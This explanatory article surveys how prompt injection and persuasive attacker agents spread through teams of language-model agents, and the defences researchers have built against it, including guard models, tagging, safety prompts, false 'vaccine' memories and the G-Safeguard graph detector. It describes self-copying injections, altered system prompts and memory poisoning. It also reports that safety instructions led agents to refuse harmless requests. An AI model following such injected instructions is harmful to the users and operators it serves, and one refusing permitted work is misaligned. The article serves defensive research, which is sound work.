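# Defences against prompt injection that spreads between language model agents over rounds of dialogue

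## How an injected instruction spreads through a team of agents

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. Security researchers first studied it in single chatbots and assistants. The problem is worse in a multi-agent system, where several language models exchange messages to complete one task, because the output of one model becomes the input of the next. An injected instruction can then reach models that never read the source it came from. Since late 2024, researchers have published attacks that spread between models this way, and defences against them.

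### Agents and the text they read

In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, and often with memory and tools, that acts and exchanges messages. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition and provisionally defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), software prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by running a function the model selected) and puts the result into the model's next prompt, repeating the cycle until the task ends.

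That cycle exposes agents to injection. A model's input holds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, along with the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, such as a web page or an email. A conventional program receives these through separate channels. Developers put markers between the parts of a language model's input, but as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the model still processes them as a single sequence, and nothing isolates the privileges of one part from those of another. The model can therefore follow an instruction written in a web page.

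NIST distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user and types the instruction, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides it in a document, web page or other resource that the model will read later. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection. Some indirect injections spread themselves. NIST's example is an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, as a computer worm would. Inside a team of agents, such an instruction would not need email, since the agents already send one another messages as part of the job.

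### A team as a directed graph

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) defines a team by each agent's role, its permitted tools and the other agents that may send it messages. In its example, six agents analyse financial documents. An orchestrator divides up the work, a retrieval agent reads company filings, a code agent runs calculations, and a compliance agent checks the results against regulations. The other two are an analysis agent and an output agent. A poisoned filing would enter the team through the retrieval agent, and the compliance agent might receive its contents in a message without ever opening the filing.

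Researchers usually draw a team of agents as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first sends its replies to the second. The pattern of arrows is the topology. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* describes three common topologies: a star, in which a central orchestrator handles all traffic; a chain, which is a fixed sequence of agents; and a mesh, in which agents write to one another without a coordinator. Other studies add trees, cycles, random graphs and the complete graph, in which every agent writes to every other.

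A round is one pass in which every agent reads its incoming messages and replies. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the schedule precisely. Each agent first writes an opening reply to the question without seeing any other agent's. Its reply in round *t* then depends on its system prompt, the original question, its own reply from round *t* − 1 and the replies from round *t* − 1 of the agents that send it messages. A claim can therefore cross at most one link per round, so an agent *d* links from the source cannot receive it before round *d*.

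Suppose eight agents are writing a leaflet for a museum that closes on Mondays. Seven have the right day, but one has read an out-of-date page and gives Tuesdays in its opening reply. No attacker is involved. The links between agents run both ways, and messages follow the *NetSafe* schedule.

In a chain with the mistaken agent at one end, only its neighbour receives the wrong day in round one. If each agent adopts and repeats the error, it reaches the third agent in round two, the fourth in round three and the eighth, at the far end, in round seven. In a star with the mistaken agent at the hub, all seven others receive it in round one. The table counts the agents the error could have reached, including the one that started with it.

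| Where the mistaken agent sits | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a chain | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Fourth place in a chain | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Outer position in a star | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Hub of a star | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The attacker's position strongly affects how an injected instruction spreads, so a comparison of topologies depends on where the experimenter puts the attacker. In *NetSafe*, the centrality scores that Yu and colleagues list for the attacker match those of an agent at the end of the chain and at the hub of the star. Their star also has more links than a plain hub and spokes. They compute a network efficiency for it (the average, over all pairs of agents, of one divided by the distance between them) of 0.833. Six agents with only a hub and five spokes would score 0.667. The higher figure fits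 a hub plus a ring connecting the outer agents.

The numbers in the table are upper limits, because an agent that receives a wrong answer may not adopt it. If one outer agent of the star is mistaken, the hub reads seven replies in round one, and six of them are right. If the hub is mistaken, each outer agent reads only the hub's wrong reply and can compare it only with its own earlier answer. The wrong reply arrives again every round for as long as its source repeats it. Corrections travel over the same links, so the mistaken agent may well read "Mondays" in its neighbours' messages and change its answer.

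Studies also define a round differently. In *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an early detector of compromised agents, agents act one after another within a round, and each reads the replies that the agents writing to it have just produced. This order is possible only if no path of messages leads back to its starting point. In a one-way chain, the wrong day could therefore travel from the first agent to the eighth in a single round. "After three rounds" can mean three links in one paper and many more in another.

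### Two threats called prompt injection

An attacker could turn the museum team's honest mistake into an attack in two different ways, and researchers call both prompt injection.

One way to spread an instruction through a team is to plant it in a document or a tool's output that an agent will read. That agent obeys the instruction and passes it on in a message to the next agent, which obeys in turn. The attacker needs access only to something the team will read, not to the team itself. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built a version that copies itself from agent to agent. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the term "prompt infection" for injection that arises inside the system through other agents.

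The other way is to alter an agent's own prompt so that it argues for a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues define prompt injection in a multi-agent system as manipulating the system prompts of some of its agents. In their multiple-choice tests, the altered agents are told to defend a given answer, give reasons for it and persuade the others. In their mathematics tests, the altered agents contradict whatever the others answer. Yu and colleagues also create their attackers by rewriting system prompts. The resulting messages contain a claim and an argument but need not contain any instruction, and the attack succeeds when the other agents accept the argument.

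Under NIST's definitions, prompt injection includes planting an instruction but not altering an agent's system prompt. *AgentVisor* (2026), which describes a defence for single agents, explicitly assumes that an attacker can change the user's query or the content the agent retrieves, but not the system prompt. Rewriting a system prompt requires operator-level access.

There is a reasonable case for altering an agent's prompt directly, since an injection from outside might make the agent behave in much the same way, and the experimenter knows from the start which agent is the attacker. But the experiment then doesn't test how an injection takes over the first agent. The defence also has to detect a wrong answer with plausible reasons, which looks like ordinary discussion, instead of an order to the reader, which would be out of place in most working messages.

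Most papers on graph detectors test the altered agent. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reuses the attack types of *G-Safeguard* and its three question sets, CSQA (common sense), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The *G-Safeguard* tests include a tool attack that is closer to a planted instruction. The attacker agent receives a tool result with a hidden instruction, extracts the instruction and sends it to the others. But it does so because its system prompt tells it to, so the experiment tests only whether the later agents obey. A third attack puts false passages into the attacker agent's memory and has it convince the others of what it concludes from them.

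### Attacker agents and infected agents

During an attack, two kinds of agent produce bad output. The attacker controls an attacker agent from the start, through its prompt, memory or tools. An infected agent works properly until messages from other agents mislead it. In the museum chain, if somebody had set the first agent to argue for Tuesdays, it would be an attacker agent, and the second agent would become infected when it repeated the claim.

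Zhou and colleagues define infection formally, assuming a judge that marks each reply as sound or as a success for the attack. The infected set at round *k* contains every agent, other than the attackers, whose opening reply was sound but whose reply in round *k* is a success for the attack. An agent that got the question wrong in its opening reply is therefore never counted as infected, even if it later agrees with the attacker. An infected agent that returns to a sound reply is left out of the set for that round. Because the definition depends only on replies, it also includes agents that change to a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the attack.

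Wang and colleagues described the compromised agents as a set that only grows from one round to the next, so no agent can recover. Zhou and colleagues object that earlier work either considers only the original attackers or classifies agents by wrong or unusual output, which groups attackers with the agents they infected. Attack success rate, the usual score in these papers, also groups them together because it measures the share of agents that behave wrongly. The distinction matters in practice because an infected agent may need only a corrected message, while an attacker agent will keep producing the same argument whatever it reads.

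### Three families of defence

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts existing defences into guardrails that inspect a model's inputs and outputs, methods that follow a threat through the interactions between agents, and constraints on actions before they happen. These groups roughly correspond to guard models, graph detectors and architectural defences. The categories overlap, and the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists *G-Safeguard*'s graph monitoring as a structural defence, alongside memory partitioning.

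A guard model is a separate classifier or language model that reads a message and decides whether to pass, block or rewrite it. Llama Guard, a widely used example from Meta, checks the input and output of a single model. A guard can act on a message before any agent reads it, without knowing how the agents are connected. It is less effective against an altered agent. The sentence "the museum closes on Tuesdays" does not look suspicious, so a guard that lacks the museum's actual hours has little reason to block it.

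Graph detectors use the topology as well as the text. They first turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A true statement and a false one can also have similar embeddings, as "closed on Mondays" and "closed on Tuesdays" probably do. A detector may therefore depend more on the surrounding argument, or on how an agent's replies compare with its neighbours'.

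Detectors usually make the comparison with a graph neural network, a model that learns from data laid out as points and links. *G-Safeguard* first represents each agent by an embedding of its replies so far, and each link by an embedding of the messages sent across it. The network then updates each agent's embedding by combining it with the embeddings of the agents that write to it and of the links between them. The first update brings in information from the agent's immediate neighbours, and a second adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. Finally, a scoring function turns each agent's embedding into a probability that the agent is under attack. During training, the network adjusts its calculations until these probabilities fit examples in which the experimenters know which agents are the attackers. Other detectors use different inputs. For example, XG-Guard, as *SAIGuard* (2026)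 describes it, analyses single tokens (words or pieces of words) as well as whole sentences.

Detection alone doesn't stop an injected instruction from spreading, so *G-Safeguard* then uses edge pruning to cut a suspected agent's outgoing links before the next round. In the museum chain, a cut after round one would stop the first agent from sending further messages, but the second might already have adopted the wrong day and could pass it on. In the star, cutting the hub's outgoing links would also separate the seven outer agents from one another.

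An architectural defence is a limit that the surrounding software enforces, such as isolation, message signing or restricted access to tools. It does not depend on recognising an attack. NIST advises designers to consider building systems on the assumption that injection can happen wherever a model receives untrusted input, for example by using several models with different permissions. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agent teams, includes a defence of this kind. One model summarises the untrusted tool result, using rules that stay the same whatever the attack. A second model, the only one that can use tools, receives only the summary.

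Such a barrier works well against a planted instruction, which does harm by getting an agent with tools to act. It helps less against an agent that argues for a wrong answer, because an accurate summary can still repeat a false claim, and a team that only answers questions may have no dangerous tools to restrict.

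## 2024: the first spreading attacks and the first defences

Before anyone had built a graph detector to find injected text, researchers showed that it could spread between agents. They worked mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old, so the success rates below are only of historical interest. The experimental designs are still relevant, and researchers built many later defences in response to them.

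### Text that copies itself

By 2024, a study called Morris II had demonstrated an attack like NIST's example, in which an email makes an assistant send more such emails. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the experiment used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. The email assistants stored incoming mail and retrieved it when writing replies, so a poisoned message could resurface later and make an assistant include both sensitive details and the message itself in an outgoing email. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers ran the test in a closed setting, not on public email.

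The Morris II study also tested a detector that flags an assistant's output when it is too similar to the input. The detector caught every attack in the test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. But it relies on the attack reproducing its own text fairly closely.

In October 2024, Lee and Tiwari applied the self-copying instruction to a single team of agents working in a chain. Only the first agent reads text from outside, whether an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others (a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer) refine what it passes on. For scams, malware and manipulated content, an attack succeeds if the last agent produces the malicious output without revealing the injected text. Data theft is harder because at least three agents with different tools must each carry out a step.

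Lee and Tiwari compared two versions of the injected instruction, one that copies itself into each agent's message and one that doesn't. They also compared global messaging, where every agent sees the complete message history, with local messaging, where an agent sees only part of what its predecessors wrote.

With global messaging, injected prompts that copied themselves did better than those that didn't in most of the scam, malware and content tests. They succeeded 13.9% more often on GPT-4o and 209% more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In data theft with more than three agents, the non-copying prompts did better, by 8.5% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying the prompt added work for agents that already had a complicated task to coordinate.

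Local messaging cut the success of the self-copying version by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on stopped the spread. The version without copying rarely got past the second agent. Restricting what agents read was therefore a partial defence, although Lee and Tiwari had included local messaging because it was a common design, not as a safeguard.

Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari nevertheless describe GPT-4o as better at recognising injections, because it ignored the injection in 66% of the failed self-copying attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These percentages cover only failed attacks, so they don't show how often either model resisted. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled the injected text, did nothing or made an error, which suggests that many attacks on it failed because it couldn't carry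 out the injected instructions.

In a second experiment, between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs instead of a fixed chain. The attacker controlled one agent from the start. The infection reached all ten agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average. With 50 agents, it took about 11 turns, little more than twice as long for five times as many agents. The infection spread quickly at first, then slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained.

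The spread in the town depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three stored memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. When the injected text did not influence that rating, agents stopped recalling it, and the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

### LLM Tagging

Lee and Tiwari's own defence, LLM Tagging, attaches a marker to every agent's reply. The marker identifies the text as coming from another agent and not from the user, whose requests the next agent should obey.

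The tag did not stop the infection on its own, and neither did the older prompt-injection safeguards that Lee and Tiwari tried without it. Attack success was much lower when they paired the tag with three of those safeguards in turn, at 0%, 3% and 16%.

The tag's failure on its own is unsurprising, because it identifies who wrote a message, but agents in a team have to act on what other agents write. A summariser, for example, can't do its job if it distrusts everything from the document reader. The tag also works only if the model notices it and draws the right conclusion from it. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues later found that text-level defences are efficient but give no robust guarantee against more sophisticated injections. This would apply to tagging, and it is a reason to treat the 0% as a result against one attack on two old models.

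### One wrong agent in five topologies

*NetSafe*, also from October 2024, tests an attack that doesn't use self-copying text. Yu and colleagues placed six GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, a cycle, a binary tree, a star or a complete graph, and set one of them to argue for a wrong answer. They measured how often the other five were right, first in their opening replies and then over nine rounds of messages. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

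The effect was clearest on the simplest task, in which the agents judged 153 factual statements, all of them true, as true or false. The table gives the accuracy of the sound agents. The last column gives the accuracy of all six agents in a control experiment with no attacker.

| Topology | Opening reply | After 3 rounds | After 9 rounds | After 9 rounds, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5% | 88.0% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
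| Complete graph | 94.1% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 93.5% |
| Cycle | 93.9% | 84.8% | 78.2% | 91.8% |
| Binary tree | 93.9% | 83.8% | 75.0% | 92.6% |
| Star | 95.0% | 80.3% | 66.8% | 92.9% |

The star topology lost 28.2 percentage points of accuracy, the figure that later papers usually quote, or 29.7% of its opening accuracy. More than half of the loss came in the first three rounds. Without an attacker, no topology lost as much as two points during discussion, so the fall was not simply the result of agents talking one another out of correct answers.

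In one of the published dialogues, from a complete graph with two attackers, an uncompromised agent is persuaded to change its answer without anything that looks like an injected command. The agent first called it true that, by the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker objected that the statement was misleading because it left out the transformation of energy. By its fourth reply the agent had accepted this objection and switched its answer to "false", and in its tenth it was defending that answer itself.

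Yu and colleagues conclude that densely connected teams are more vulnerable because misinformation spreads through them more intensely. The gap between the star and the chain fits this conclusion, but the results for the complete graph do not. That graph has every possible link, yet it came second on the factual statements and first on school mathematics, where it lost only about one point.

The replies each agent reads may explain more than the number of links. In the complete graph, a sound agent receives one wrong reply and four from other sound agents. The *NetSafe* star appears to have an outer ring, so each outer agent receives the attacker's reply from the hub and only two others. If agents partly follow the majority, the complete graph protects them better. A second attacker should weaken that protection, and it did. The complete graph then ended at 58.5% on the factual statements,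 almost level with the star at 57.0%, while the chain still ended at 81.4%.

The attacker's position made little difference. On common-sense questions, the star network ended at 53.5% with the attacker at the hub and 55.5% with the attacker outside it. Even an attacker outside the hub is at most two links from every other agent.

A network's safety has proved difficult to predict from its graph alone. In a 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues reported that networks were safer when their agents were further from the attacker on average. In the published version of 2025, they concluded that such calculations do not reflect actual safety well. Network efficiency had an average rank correlation of only 0.07 with the measured accuracy, while their own measure, based on how many shortest paths an attacker could affect, reached 0.37. The comparison covered five topologies, which is too few to show much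 about either measure.

The model made a larger difference than the topology. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, accuracy on factual statements began between 76% and 79% and ended at 28.6% in the chain and 9.4% in the star. Haiku's accuracy in its safest topology was therefore far lower than another model's in its most dangerous one. Yu and colleagues present these runs as evidence that other models behave similarly. The effect does have the same direction, but its size differs greatly.

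Yu and colleagues also tested attackers that spread stereotypes or harmful content. Teams of GPT-4o-mini agents still recognised stereotypes almost perfectly in all five topologies. In a test of harmful content with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a single sound agent among five attackers had an average toxicity score of about 0.10, against 0.92 for the attackers. They call this "aggregation safety" and attribute it to the safety training of the individual models. The protection doesn't hold for every model, however. A chain of agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96% to 69% on the stereotypes.

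Later research has not found a safest arrangement either. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* compares a single GPT-4o agent with a star, in which an orchestrator directs one executor step by step. Which design was safer depended on the task. On browser tasks, the star completed 3% of the harmful requests and the single agent 10%. On coding tasks, the star completed 25% and the single agent 9.4%. The harmful requests came from the user, so these results do not measure the spread of an injection.

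### Safety instructions and false memories

*NetSafe* measured the damage but offered no defence beyond advice on design. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested four defences and measured their drawbacks. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After normal work had begun, an attacker sent one agent a malicious instruction. The attack succeeded if any agent then ordered the laboratory robot to carry out a reaction that would cause an explosion.

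Two of the defences add a safety instruction to every agent's system prompt. The passive version tells agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also tells them to work against the spread. The other two, which Peigné and colleagues call vaccines, give every agent a false first memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. The agent remembers refusing in the passive vaccine, and also remembers warning the others in the active one. None of the four defences mentions chemicals or explosions, so they had to work against a kind of attack they did not describe.

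Peigné and colleagues ran 36 simulations for each pairing of a defence with one of five OpenAI models, using 12 malicious instructions. To measure whether the defences made agents less cooperative, they also gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents carried out. The table shows the averages over the five models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
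|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents reject harmless requests as well as malicious ones. The effect was strongest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With either instruction it never caused an explosion, a perfect security result, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one.

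The vaccines did not measurably reduce helpfulness in this test. Their security advantage over instructions is less certain. The active vaccine scored about two points higher than the active instruction, with a standard error of two points on each figure, and the passive vaccine prevented fewer explosions than either instruction. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that vaccination did better than instructions in the study on both security and helpfulness, which overstates the passive vaccine's effect on security.

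Results also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini caused an explosion in half of its simulations with or without the passive vaccine. GPT-3.5 Turbo was less safe with either instruction than with no defence. Each cell had only 36 simulations, so some of this variation will be noise.

A simulation also counts as safe if the laboratory survives, even if several agents followed the injected instruction. Peigné and colleagues therefore had a model classify the agents' behaviour after the attack, and found that both vaccines and instructions reduced the number of compromised messages. They acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks in one kind of workplace, and that agents' willingness to accept odd requests is a rough measure of how well they work together.

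The agents mostly rewrote the malicious instruction for the recipient, as people do when they delegate, rather than repeating it word for word. The new wording could make it sound like an ordinary work order. A detector like the one in Morris II, which looks for output that resembles input, would therefore have less evidence of an attack.

### From the entrance to the messages inside

These studies encouraged the belief that checking only the input that enters a multi-agent system is not enough, because this misses the messages that agents send one another. Lee and Tiwari explain that once one agent is compromised, the next attack comes from an agent inside the system.

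None of the three experiments on teams compared a guard at the entrance with one inside, so the case for a guard inside is an inference, and it is stronger for some attacks than for others. In *Prompt Infection*, the malicious text enters through a document, and a good enough guard could stop it there. But if the guard misses it once, nothing checks the copies. With the laboratory agents, later copies may also look different from the first. In *NetSafe*, the attacker is already a member of the team, so a guard that reads only incoming documents would not check its arguments.

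In April 2026, *Architecture matters for multi agent security* still described most defensive work as input and output filtering designed for single agents. *G-Safeguard*, by Wang and colleagues, was an early exception that looked for compromised agents in the graph of messages between them.

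## February 2025: finding compromised agents from the graph of messages

Wang and colleagues released G-Safeguard as a preprint in February 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced XG-Guard in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, call G-Safeguard pioneering. Most later graph detectors reuse its parts or try to fix them.

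Wang and colleagues criticised guards such as Llama Guard for ignoring an agent's neighbours, and argued that a defence built for one team rarely suits another with different agents, tools or links. G-Safeguard therefore reads the whole team's messages at the end of every round, using a network that doesn't depend on the team's size.

### The utterance graph

Wang and colleagues call their graph a multi-agent utterance graph. It has the same points and arrows as the agent team's topology, and each point and arrow also has an embedding of *D* numbers.

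The embedding for each point in the graph covers all of that agent's replies so far. Wang and colleagues suggest MiniLM, a small text-embedding model, but used a similar model, SentenceBERT, in their experiments.

By the third round, a link may have carried several messages, or only one if the team changes its links as it works. G-Safeguard embeds each message separately, then condenses the embeddings into *D* numbers with a fusion function learned during training. The order of the messages doesn't affect the result, so a link that carried "Mondays" and then "Tuesdays" gets the same embedding as one that carried them in the reverse order. Discarding the order is odd, because a change of answer is the main sign of infection. The embedding of the agent's own history may preserve some of the order. Zhou and colleagues later gave their detector the difference between an agent's last two replies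 as a separate input.

The link embeddings may also add less than they seem to. In Wang and colleagues' schedule, an agent reads the full replies of the agents that write to it. If each agent sends the same reply to all its neighbours, a link's embedding mostly repeats what is already in the sender's. Link embeddings should matter more in teams whose agents write different things to different recipients.

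Pan and colleagues also point out that an embedding of a whole reply can hide a few telling words, such as a short injected instruction in a long and otherwise harmless answer. An operator can't tell from the embedding which words caused a flag.

### From embeddings to a probability

The graph neural network updates every agent's embedding in a series of *L* layers. Leaving out the round number, the update is:

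hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = COMB( hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, AGGR{ ψ(hⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, eⱼᵢ) : j ∈ N(i) } )

*i* is the agent to update, *N*(*i*) is the set of neighbours that send it messages, and *j* stands for each neighbour in turn. *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the embedding of agent *i* after layer *l*, and *h*ᵢ⁽⁰⁾ comes from the utterance graph. *e*ⱼᵢ is the embedding of the link from *j* to *i*. The function ψ (psi) merges a neighbour's embedding with that of the link, AGGR pools the results for all neighbours into one list, and COMB combines that list with the agent's own embedding from the previous layer.

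For ψ, Wang and colleagues follow Chen and Chen (2021), in *Edge-Featured Graph Attention Network*. Chen and Chen wanted to classify points in graphs where the links hold much of the evidence. One of their examples is a trading network in which some users may be acting illegally, and the amounts that a user pays and receives may reveal more than the user's own record. Their network decides how much attention to pay to each neighbour:

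sᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a · [hᵢ ‖ hⱼ ‖ eᵢⱼ] )

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The sign ‖ joins the embeddings of the two points and their link end to end. Multiplying the result by *a*, a list of weights that the network learns, gives one number. LeakyReLU shrinks this number if it is negative and leaves it unchanged if it is positive, which gives the neighbour's score, *s*ᵢⱼ. The second line turns the scores into shares, αᵢⱼ, that add up to one, with *k* running over all the neighbours and the point itself. If this set has three members, with scores of 0, 0 and 2, the third gets a share of about 79%. The point's new embedding is the sum of the set's embeddings, weighted by these shares and then passed through another simple function.

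In Chen and Chen's version, a link affects how much weight a neighbour gets, but the link's own embedding is merged into the result only in a final step. Their network also updates the link embeddings from layer to layer, whereas the G-Safeguard formula keeps them fixed within a round. ψ in G-Safeguard takes only the neighbour and the link as inputs, while Chen and Chen's weights also depend on the receiving agent. The published formulas therefore give the general form of the calculation but don't specify some of the arithmetic.

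After the last layer, a scoring function *f* reduces each agent's embedding to one number, and a sigmoid turns that number into a probability:

pᵢ = σ( f(hᵢ⁽ᴸ⁾) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A raw score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The paper does not state how high the probability must be before G-Safeguard flags an agent, although this threshold determines how many attackers it misses and how many sound agents it cuts off. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, avoided choosing a threshold in their tests by always flagging the three agents with the highest scores, and every test had exactly three attackers. A real operator would not know the number of attackers, and in a team with none, this rule would cut off three sound agents.

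### Edge pruning

G-Safeguard then removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent from the next round's topology:

E⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ← E⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ∖ { (i → j) : i ∈ F⁽ᵗ⁾, j ∈ V }

*E*⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ is the set of links planned for round *t* + 1, *F*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the set of agents flagged at the end of round *t*, *V* is the set of all agents, and ∖ means "without".

The cut works in one direction only, so a flagged agent still receives messages and replies to them, but no other agent reads its replies. A flagged agent that is infected, rather than an attacker, can therefore still read a correction. Miao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues instead describe cutting the links in both directions, which would prevent the agent from reading one. The formula covers only the next round and doesn't specify whether an agent gets its links back if its score later falls.

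Pruning also only partly protects the final answer. Wang and colleagues combine all the agents' replies at the end, by majority vote in their tests, and the pruning rule doesn't remove a flagged agent's vote. In a team of eight, one attacker's vote has little effect, but three attackers need to persuade only two other agents to get a majority.

Wang and colleagues suggest that operators could replace or supplement the cut by passing a flagged agent's output through a commercial content filter or by warning the user.

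### One pass through four agents

Suppose four agents, A to D, are working on the museum leaflet, and an attacker has altered B to argue that the museum closes on Tuesdays. A writes to B and D, B writes to C, and C writes to D. In round one they speak in alphabetical order, each reading the replies it has just received. C reads only B's reply and adopts the wrong day, while D reads replies from both A and C and sticks with Mondays.

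At the end of the round, four agent embeddings and four link embeddings enter the network. In the first layer, B's embedding is updated with A's, which disagrees with it. C's embedding is updated with B's, which agrees with it, and D's is updated with two embeddings, one that agrees with it and one that doesn't. No agent writes to A, so A's embedding reflects only its own reply. In the second layer, C's embedding gains some information about what A told B, and D's gains some about what B told C. The scoring function then produces raw scores, which are invented here for illustration.

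| Agent | Reads | Reply | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no one | Mondays | −3 | 5% |
| B (attacker) | A | Tuesdays | 2 | 88% |
| C (infected) | B | Tuesdays | −0.5 | 38% |
| D | A and C | Mondays | −2 | 12% |

B and D both contradict an agent that writes to them, so disagreement alone can't identify B as compromised. The network must rely on another signal, probably in how B argues.

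With a cut-off of 50%, G-Safeguard flags only B and removes the link from B to C. C then receives no messages in round two, so it gets nothing new from B to spread, but also no correction from an uncompromised agent. It still has the wrong day in its memory and its link to D is intact, so it may well repeat "Tuesdays" to D. A cut-off of 30% would also flag C and leave D receiving messages only from A, but in other conversations it would block messages from more uncompromised agents.

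The attacker would be harder to detect in A's position. The update formula moves information along the arrows, from sender to receiver, so the embeddings of the agents that A misleads never affect A's own. The network would have to classify A by its text alone, as a guard model does. Every team that follows this schedule has at least one agent in that position, because the schedule requires a graph without loops, which always has an agent that receives no messages from the others.

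### Training on labelled attacks

Training on recorded attacks adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −mean of [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

The label *y*ᵢ is 1 if agent *i* is under attack and 0 if it isn't, so one of the two terms is always zero. The loss is the mean over agents and rounds, and confident mistakes add the most to it. In the museum example, the network gives B a probability of 88%, which adds 0.13 to the sum. A probability of 12% would have added 2.13.

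To produce the conversations, Wang and colleagues generated random graphs with 20% to 100% of the possible links and combined them with questions from CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K. They drew 800 samples from these combinations, made some of the agents attackers and recorded the discussions. For tool attacks, they used InjecAgent, a public collection of injections hidden in tool results, and kept only the cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini. For memory attacks, they followed the set-up of an earlier study, PoisonRAG. They trained the detector on conversations from teams running on GPT-4o-mini, then applied it to teams running on other models.

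How they labelled infected agents is less clear. They describe a set of attacked agents that grows as the attack spreads, and say that G-Safeguard identifies both the original attackers and the agents they infect. But the label in their loss formula is not indexed by round, which suggests that it stays the same throughout. Zhou and colleagues read the method as covering only the original attackers.

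The label given to an agent like C affects what the detector learns. If C is labelled sound, its score of 38% is too high, so training lowers the scores of similar agents and the detector learns to clear agents that repeat the attacker's claim. If C is labelled attacked, training raises those scores, and the detector learns to cut off agents that have only been misled.

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the attackers and can easily label them, but a company that runs a team of agents does not know in advance which ones are compromised. Miao and colleagues argue that real attacks are rare and disguised, which makes labelled examples hard to collect, and that a detector trained on one kind of attack may not recognise another. In their tests, G-Safeguard was much worse at detecting a type of attack that was missing from its training data.

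### From eight agents to eighty

Wang and colleagues trained one detector on teams of eight agents and ran it, without retraining, on teams of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Recording enough conversations in large teams would have been very expensive, since the number of pairs that could exchange messages rises from 28 in a team of eight to 3,160 in a team of 80.

The idea that makes this possible is older than language model agents. Many early methods for graphs learned a separate embedding for each point, so they could not embed a point that was absent during training. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which instead learns functions that compute any point's embedding, including a new point's, from its own features and those of its neighbours. Hamilton and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on some graphs of interacting proteins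 and tested it on others.

G-Safeguard works in the same way. The functions ψ, COMB and *f* all take lists of a fixed length and apply to each agent in turn, and none of the learned parts is tied to a particular agent or to the number of agents. Only AGGR has to handle a varying number of inputs. It can do this if it uses something like an average, because the average of 70 embeddings has as many numbers as the average of seven. An average also ignores order, which suits neighbours that have no natural order. G-Safeguard could score an agent added halfway through a task using only that agent's replies and links.

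The detector can run on 80 agents, but it may not be accurate at that size. In a complete graph, an attacker could supply one-seventh of what a neighbour reads if there are eight agents, but only one seventy-ninth if there are 80. With equal weights, the attacker would then contribute almost nothing to the neighbour's embedding. Attention can compensate only if the weights learned in small teams still pick out the right messages. The number of layers is also fixed, so a two-layer network still uses information from at most two links away in a much larger graph. In Wang and colleagues' tests, G-Safeguard lowered attack success after three rounds at all five sizes, which suggests that these effects were not severe there.

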